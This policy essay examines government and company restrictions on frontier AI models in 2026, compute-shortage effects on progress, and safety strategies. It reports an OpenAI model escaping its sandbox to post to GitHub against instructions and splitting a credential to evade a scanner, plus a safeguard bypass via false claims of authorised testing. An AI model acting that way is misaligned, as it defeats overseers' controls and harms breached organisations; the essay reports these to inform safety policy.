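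The order came close to what Leicht had predicted a few weeks earlier, though it took no model away from anyone. Eight weeks after Glasswing began, the idea of a trusted partner had moved from one company's programme into government policy, and officials had gained a say in who qualified. The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with trusted partners before the public can use it.

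The framework was due in early August, but two major models arrived in June, before the agencies had agreed on a procedure for them.

### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which was for general use, has filters called classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

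On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control letter from the Commerce Department. Accounts of what it required differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, and some news reports called it a ban on foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it more exactly as a requirement that Anthropic get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States.

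Under the letter, Americans could therefore keep using both models. They lost access anyway, because the letter took effect immediately and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, switched off both models for everyone. The company said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available.

Mayer Brown and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) both date the Commerce Department's first letter to 12 June and its second to 26 June, although Mayer Brown also describes the gap as one week. In the second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use the safer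 Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When the controls ended, only some US organisations had regained access to it, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Some foreign partners therefore had to wait even after the legal barrier was lifted.

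The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the directive took a useful product from many people without preventing anyone from getting the capability described in the report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but when access resumed on 1 July, the model was the same and only the filter had improved.

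Users got back slightly less than they had lost, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of compute for government research. Lutnick had mentioned the company's commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" when he restored Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

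### Whether using a model is an export

The directive's legal basis was new and is still in doubt. The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 statute, lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from its own regulations, lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence because they might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that nobody had used the second power to cover every foreign person regardless of country.

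Both powers apply to exports, and it is unclear whether sending a question to a model and reading the answer counts as one, since the user never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, Commerce's export-control bureau took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

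Distillation is probably the best argument for the government's position. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then selling the answers comes close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review argues in response that the export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The argument also fits this directive badly, because the government was worried about a way to find software flaws, and a user can find them without copying the model.

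Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls were withdrawn a week later, which left open whether they were legal. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and that it did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A future Commerce Secretary could presumably send another such letter just as quickly.

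### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026) and told the government who they were. Commerce Department staff ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

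The request had no legal force. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) recounts that, after Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official objected that no permission was needed and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the request, because its main competitor's best model was off the market at the time due to a letter from the same government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited release the best route to a wide one and said that it should not become the long-term default.

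The request also held back much more than a dangerous capability. The restriction covered all three sizes of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Roodman and Bye later used the smallest, Luna, to show how far the cost of answering science questions had fallen. The public therefore had to wait for cheaper ways to do things it could already do. OpenAI had judged that even the largest model, Sol, fell short of the most serious level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

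### From July to December

Access widened again in the second half of the year. On 1 September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work. This was a change from Glasswing, which began with organisations that Anthropic picked, though Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept. It runs a similar programme for biologists.

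The next pair of models followed on 9 November, when Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 was generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the vetted version's starting price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Companies still needed approval to buy the model, but its price had fallen by about two-thirds in seven months, at least per token. Leicht had not expected later versions of Mythos to become cheaper than the first.

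Three weeks later, Anthropic closed part of this route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced a delay to the training of the next model. As with Glasswing, Anthropic made the decision itself, and nobody lost access to a model they were already using. The pause has no end date, and Anthropic will judge whether the filters have improved enough to end it.

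The pause could also widen the gap in access between the public and Anthropic's staff. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. After that, its researchers could be using a model that the public cannot have until the filters are ready.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's government also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

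Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, and technology that developers have already published is exempt. The draft is less clear about open-weight models that Chinese companies want to publish next year. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but the authorities could still refuse or delay a licence. The list may change before it becomes final, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

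China's draft does almost the reverse of what the United States did in June, when the Commerce Department treated the use of a model as an export and cut off access as a service. The draft leaves that access alone and restricts the transfer of the technology. A transfer would allow a foreign company to run a model without depending on a supplier in China.

### How far the record supports a lasting trend

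The restrictions on particular models varied a great deal in length.

| Restriction | Who decided | Legal basis | Who went without | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | None needed | Everyone outside Glasswing | 9 weeks until Fable 5, which has the risky cyber capabilities blocked |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, from 7 May | OpenAI | None needed | Everyone except approved defenders | Full version also restricted |
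| Fable 5, from 12 June | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to US users | Export-control letter, disputed | All users | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | As for Fable 5 | As for Fable 5 | All Glasswing partners | 14 days for listed organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days |
| New Anthropic models, from 30 November | Anthropic | None needed | The general public | No end date |

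The government's two restrictions were the shortest. Both ended in less than three weeks, after further tests and talks, and Anthropic put two more generations of Fable on general sale by November. People who wanted a frontier model for ordinary work lost very little time over the year. This counts against the idea that general access is steadily narrowing, and the delays were shorter than the few months Leicht predicted.

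Leicht's prediction has held up better for cybersecurity and biology. Eight months after Glasswing began, users still have to pass developer checks to get Anthropic's strongest capabilities in either field. Access has widened here too, as more organisations qualify than in April, but they still need approval, and each new Mythos model has initially been restricted in the same way. Anthropic's November pause suggests that general release could also become conditional, though the pause is only five days old and is weak evidence of a lasting change.

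The record supports some of Leicht's causes more than others. Fear of misuse was behind nearly every American restriction, and the government went from informal objections in April to an export-control letter in June. Nobody gave copying as the main reason for any of these restrictions. Compute came up only in the White House's reported objection to the Glasswing expansion, and Anthropic denied that it was a problem. Anthropic's tighter limits in the spring showed that compute did restrict how much ordinary customers could use, but there is little sign that it determined who could use the most capable models.

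For anyone who depends on a model, the speed of the June directive matters more than how long it lasted. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, with no notice to customers. The government ordered this without a new law or a court hearing, on evidence it had described to Anthropic only verbally. Anyone planning around access to a particular model now has to allow for losing it overnight, even if it would probably come back within a month.

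### Restriction by order and by shortage

An order and a chip shortage have some of the same effects, including that being willing to pay is no longer enough. Nvidia could buy only as much capacity as TSMC would give it, and a bank outside Glasswing could not buy Mythos Preview. The remaining access tends to go to those with an established position. In June these were US operators of critical infrastructure, and in a shortage they would be companies that own chips or have long contracts. Foreign customers are likely to do badly in both cases.

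The June directive and a supply shock differ most in how quickly they begin and end. The directive cut off all of a model's users in one evening, and the government reversed it by letter 18 days later. Chatbot users would hardly notice a supply shock in its first weeks, but a government could not end it by sending a letter.

An order can also target a single model, and it binds only those the government can reach. The June directive, for example, had no effect on Kimi K2.7. A shock would make every model harder to run on a large scale. It would affect dangerous and harmless uses alike, whereas Anthropic's filters are meant to distinguish between them.

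Ordering a service to stop also frees the chips that were running it. When Fable 5 went offline, its users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the world's total compute was unchanged. A similar order during a supply shock would do more harm because other developers would have little spare capacity, and customers who lost one model might not find another provider able to serve them.

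## Whether capability keeps rising when compute stops growing

A chip supply shock would leave developers with roughly the compute they already have. AI could still improve, because developers also find better algorithms and can give research a larger share of their chips. Progress might only slow, with each new level of capability arriving later than it otherwise would. It might stall, with the best models no better than they were a year earlier. Or the best models might keep improving inside the companies that build them while the public gets less, because developers withdraw models, lower usage limits or offer weaker models at the old price. Customers could easily mistake this for a stall, because they wouldn't see the improvements.

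### How a freeze slows research

The economist Li Gan has proposed a simple equation for the pace of AI research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes it as:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace, dF/dt, is how much F rises each month. K is the developer's total installed compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so x × K is research compute. φ(F) is research productivity, which depends on F because AI models help with the research. Gan assumes it is ten times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the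 pace.

Gan's developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it would have four times as much. If a shock freezes its compute, the pace of progress after a year, at any given capability, is (1/4)^½, or half, of what it would have been. Raising the capability research share from 50% to 75% multiplies that pace by (75/50)^½, or about 1.22, which brings it to about 61% of what it would have been without the shock. If safety research keeps its 5%, the customers' share falls from 45% to 20%.

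Customers therefore lose much more compute than research does. If the developer had 100 units of compute before the shock, its customers would have 20 units a year later, instead of the 180 they would have had without the shock. Their compute would be eight-ninths lower, but their service would fall by less because better algorithms let each chip do more work. Even so, a shock can clearly cut access more than it cuts progress.

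A developer might not go this far, because revenue from customers helps pay for the chips. In a shortage, though, it could charge the remaining customers more. Real developers may also have less compute to take from customers than the one in this example. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending.

Over a longer period, progress under the equation is slower but doesn't stall. At full speed, Gan's developer goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With K frozen from the start, this takes about 32 months at a 50% research share, or 26 if the share is 75% throughout. Progress still speeds up, because each better model raises φ. At the 50% share, the first half of the scale takes about 24 months and the second half less than eight.

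These results depend on two assumptions. The first is the value of ε, which Gan chose rather than estimated. If ε were 1, the pace after a year's freeze would be 25% of what it would have been without the freeze, or 38% with the larger research share. If ε were 0.25, the figures would be 71% and 78%. The second assumption, which matters more, is that better models can make up for the experiments that researchers lack the compute to run. Otherwise, φ could not rise tenfold on a fixed stock of chips.

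### Whether new algorithms need more compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by a large group of experts, reports that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes between a half and a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier. Multiplied together, the two rates give 10- to 30-fold growth a year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, only the two- to sixfold growth would remain, which is 30% to 53% as many doublings a year as before.

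Training runs could also keep growing for a while on a fixed stock of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A developer in that position could make its final runs five times larger each year for about 17 months before they took up all its research compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure of one to two years for a milder case, in which the total stock keeps growing, but more slowly. However, larger training runs would take compute away from the experiments that produce new algorithms.

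Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute past innovations had needed. The study covered 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers had used all 36 in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, or in their predecessors. Barnett used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the number of computing operations in its experiments and the power of the hardware, then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various compute caps.

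Even very strict caps, set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 (a 2019 model) or eight H100 chips, would each have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A supply shock would leave the leading developers with far more than eight chips. If current trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, enough to run some 1,700 such experiments at once if it did nothing else. But among innovations that need a significant amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the number of typical experiments that a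 fixed stock of chips could support would fall by about 60% each year. Barnett expects researchers would adapt by running smaller experiments and abandoning unpromising ones sooner.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute innovation takes. They cover published experiments but leave out failed attempts, much of the later testing at larger scale, and anything that companies like OpenAI and Google have kept secret. They also exclude post-training, the later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

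Counting innovations also gives a small improvement the same weight as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the size of each improvement by removing innovations from small language models and checking how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gain was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones.

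Unlike the other changes, two save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

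The Transformer shows how this fits with Barnett's result. Its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips, much weaker than H100s, so Barnett's hardware cap would have allowed it. But most of its value appeared only later. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extrapolate to roughly 350 times at the scale of 2023. If the stock of chips stopped growing, developers would keep the advantages their algorithms have at today's scale, but those advantages would stop growing too. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise an idea that pays off only at a larger scale. The 88% figure is rough because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million weights and leaves out reinforcement learning.

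Capability is most likely to stall if research depends almost entirely on experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) analyzes this case. It measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. If compute for experiments is the only limit on new algorithms, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. With no growth in compute, algorithms would still improve, but each doubling of their efficiency would take longer than the one before.

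Whitfill and colleagues applied this to a slowdown much milder than a freeze, based on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would under the simple trend. Their assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed amount of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can replace experiments. They estimated staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how far these companies moved from people to chips as chips became relatively cheaper. The result is an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means one input can readily replace the other and a value near 0 means more of one is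 useless without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted compute. When they counted operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that more or better researchers could make up for missing chips. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best model, it was about zero. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The second result is also less discouraging for progress under a compute freeze than it looks, because if nobody can train a larger model, experiments near the frontier stop needing more compute, and the same chips can run as many each year as before.

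Cunningham and colleagues, who reviewed this evidence in September 2026, still found it inconclusive. They calculate that AI progress would speed up without any growth in compute or in the number of human researchers if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain per point is 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. At 9%, progress with a fixed stock of compute would continue but gradually slow. Above 15%, it would speed up, and a shortage of new chips would do much less to hold back those who already had chips.

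The evidence therefore suggests that progress would slow rather than stall, at least in the first few years after a shock. This is still a guess, because no one has yet seen frontier research done with a fixed stock of chips.

### Why a six-week delay costs only days

Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

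*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep testing new algorithms with help from their best existing model, use the pretraining chips for other work, and improve existing models through post-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into AI that outperforms human AI researchers. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better algorithms it has found in the meantime.

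Keeping new models out of research has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting 14 days before using each new model for capability research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

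A supply shock would be harder to work around. Without one, Anthropic can expect more chips while it waits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that a developer that slows down or pauses while its compute grows reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had, so a voluntary slowdown delays the developer less. If the developer in the paper halves its research share, it reaches the top of the capability scale 4.1 months late when compute keeps growing and 7.5 months late when it does not. A shock would remove the benefit of that growth and leave fewer chips than planned for experiments and post-training as well as for pretraining.

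### What happens when supply returns

If research continues through a chip shortage, capability could jump suddenly when chips return, because researchers might have ideas they couldn't use at full scale during the shortage. People who study AI policy call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and nobody prevented them, especially through larger training runs.

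Larsen and colleagues write that under a voluntary limit on pretraining, companies would keep discovering algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended or one company broke it, "very quick catch-up growth" could bring capability close to the old trend. Rivals might also steal the unused algorithms.

How large the jump would be depends on how compute comes back. Suppose that a shock freezes compute for the first year of Gan's 18-month scenario, and that research keeps its 50% share. Gan's equation then gives these results:

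| Compute | Time to reach the top of the scale |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, with no shock | 18 months |
| Frozen for a year, then all the missing chips arrive at once | About 20 months |
| Frozen for a year, then doubles every six months again | About 25 months |
| Frozen throughout | About 32 months |

If all the missing chips arrive at once, the pace immediately doubles. The developer covers the last four-fifths of the scale in less than eight months and finishes only about two months late. Anyone who had used the slow year to judge how much time was left would have badly overestimated it. If growth instead resumes at its old rate, the pace doesn't change suddenly, and the developer finishes seven months late.

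So a jump requires supply to recover quickly. Developers would also need data centres and electricity ready for the new chips, and would have to give many of the chips to research even though their customers had been waiting for them too. Ideas developed during the shortage would also have to work at a larger scale, which is uncertain because Barnett expects scarcity to push researchers towards innovations that suit small amounts of compute.

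The main argument against a large jump is that a long shortage and a quick recovery are unlikely to go together. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, researchers would have years to build up unused ideas, but chips would return only gradually as new fabs opened. Larger orders also take longer to deliver and install. In its projection, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock adds a year to the lead time. After a blockade that left the fabs intact, supply could recover within months, but the blockade would probably be too short for many ideas to build up. The worst case might be a long quarantine in which TSMC kept making chips it could not ship.

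A shortage would also leave fewer ideas unused than a voluntary limit, because developers could apply each improvement on the chips they had as soon as they found it. Only ideas that need larger training runs would go unused. The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that such ideas can be extremely valuable, but that researchers may not recognise them until they have the compute to try them.

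The history of the land speed record gives some support to both sides. According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend, and another pause followed. After an earlier pause, it had continued rising at about the same rate as before.

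Even if progress did jump later, the earlier slowdown could still have been useful. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained beforehand. That time would probably be less useful in a supply shock than in a planned slowdown, because safety researchers would be short of chips too.

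## Plans that rely on wide public use or steadily rising capability

Several well-known plans for making AI safe depend on the public using each new model, or on models improving in steady steps. A chip shortage could end both conditions, and developers' own restrictions could end public use. One can test a plan by listing its steps, marking those that depend on either condition, and supposing that the condition no longer holds. The plan may then fail, weaken, survive or even improve.

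### Learning from public release

OpenAI releases models gradually and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, so it made sense to hold back even weak models, as the company did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last.

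Under this plan, the developer releases a model somewhat better than its predecessor. Large numbers of people use it in ways the developer did not foresee, which reveals problems while the model is still too weak for them to be disastrous. The developer fixes these problems, while schools, employers and governments get used to what the model can do. The next model is only a little more capable, so the lessons still apply to it. The plan therefore needs wide access to reveal unforeseen problems and steady growth in capability to keep the lessons relevant. OpenAI describes this steady growth as "an advantage for safety".

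Developers can learn from internal use some of what they would otherwise learn from public use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods and available only to a limited group of staff. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise.

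OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It learned all of this without any public use of the model.

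Staff are less likely to discover how criminals will use a model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren describes a not very skilled hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Testers can pose as criminals, but they have to think of the trick first. Learning from real crimes, however, means that victims are harmed, in this case at least 14 companies, and the details came from outside researchers who obtained the hacker's files.

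Rare failures are also harder to find with few users. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million sessions. In ten million public sessions, the developer should expect about ten cases. If selected customers run only 50,000 sessions, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^50,000, or about 5%. Internal use is better at revealing failures that the work itself makes more likely, as with OpenAI's long tasks, but it has no such advantage for failures that depend on who the user is, such as a child or someone in a mental health crisis.

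Society would lose more than the developer would. Leicht argues that people work out how to live and work with AI by using it. If only banks and software companies have the newest model, teachers can't find out what it does to homework, and voters have little idea what their governments should be preparing for. OpenAI has said it may one day limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself. A better vaccine or a software patch would spread the model's benefits, but people would learn very little about the model from it.

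Iterative deployment therefore works less well when access narrows. The developer can still learn how its own model misbehaves, but the plan also relies on society adapting, and that part largely fails. OpenAI said in July that its experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is fair if the term covers a closely watched trial among staff, but such a trial does nothing to prepare anyone else.

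The loss of steady growth in capability could help or hurt. Slower growth would give everyone who still has access longer to adjust to each model. But if capability jumps when chip supplies recover, the lessons of the last widely used model may not carry over. OpenAI warns that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive".

### Preparing before a capability spreads

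Other plans aim to prepare for the spread of AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability becomes clearly foreseeable and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their defences. Toner's examples include teaching utilities about AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

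Toner's argument depends on distinguishing frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to track the most advanced systems has a frontier target and can watch a few very large computing clusters. A government worried that a novice could use AI to build a bioweapon has a fixed-capability target, and the necessary computing gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land. A government with a fixed-capability target can therefore use the time before the capability spreads, but it can't expect to delay the spread permanently.

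*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what to do in the meantime. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on development and spread. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes both as given and acts on the later stages. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into handing over secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy).

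Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this.

Both plans expect access to widen and treat this as the reason to hurry, but neither needs it to widen, so a shortage should give them more time. We can roughly estimate how much from the growth rates in *Meek Models*, where a training budget goes 3.9 times as far each year. At that rate, a small group can afford a capability that now costs 100 times its budget after ln(100)/ln(3.9), or 3.4 years. This rises to 4.5 years if hardware stops improving, and to 6.7 years if the price of compute also rises tenfold.

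Those figures apply to someone who trains a model from scratch. Most people get capabilities much sooner because another developer publishes a model's weights. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was only four to seven months behind the frontier. A chip shortage can't lengthen the buffer for models people have already downloaded.

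Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make such models much better at hacking. In 2026, for example, the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. He used a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory and directs its work. Those models are not open-weight, but people can also build a harness around a downloaded model, which takes far less compute than training a new model. The buffer can therefore run out during a shortage.

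Secrecy can also shorten the buffer by delaying its start, because outsiders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Defenders would not have had this warning if OpenAI had kept both the model and the finding to itself.

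Many of the preparations don't need frontier AI. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, and a city can do both with the computers it has. Other measures, such as scanning a utility's software for flaws or looking for early signs of an outbreak in health records, need AI. In a shortage, the organisations that most need these tools might be unable to get them. If a war or blockade had caused the shortage and also damaged the economy, they would probably be short of money too.

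The first part of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle would also work less well. They want to use staged releases, usage statistics and incident reports to learn where harm is likely, but these provide less information when few people use a model. On balance, preparation improves where the work is slow and physical, as with vaccines and power supplies, and weakens where it depends on having the newest model. Toner limits the argument to misuse. Preparation offers no protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, and it may not be enough if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years.

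### Giving defenders the best models first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has argued for defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than those that favour attackers. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and give defenders access to them. Project Glasswing applied this idea to cybersecurity. Defenders get the most capable model first and use it to find flaws, software developers write fixes, and everyone installs them before attackers have a comparable model.

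Narrow access helps this plan at first, because attackers have to wait. But the fixes must then reach everyone, and Glasswing had trouble with this step. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Aspen Digital, the scan found 23,019 possible flaws, and by 22 May checks had confirmed 1,587 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of these, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

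Finding more flaws helps only those who can act on them, and publishing a flaw also helps attackers. Aspen Digital reports that, on average, attackers exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure. Organisations take a median of 43 days to resolve flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, up from 32. When a well-equipped defender finds a flaw and the maintainer publishes a fix, an organisation that needs six weeks to install it may be less safe during those weeks than it was before.

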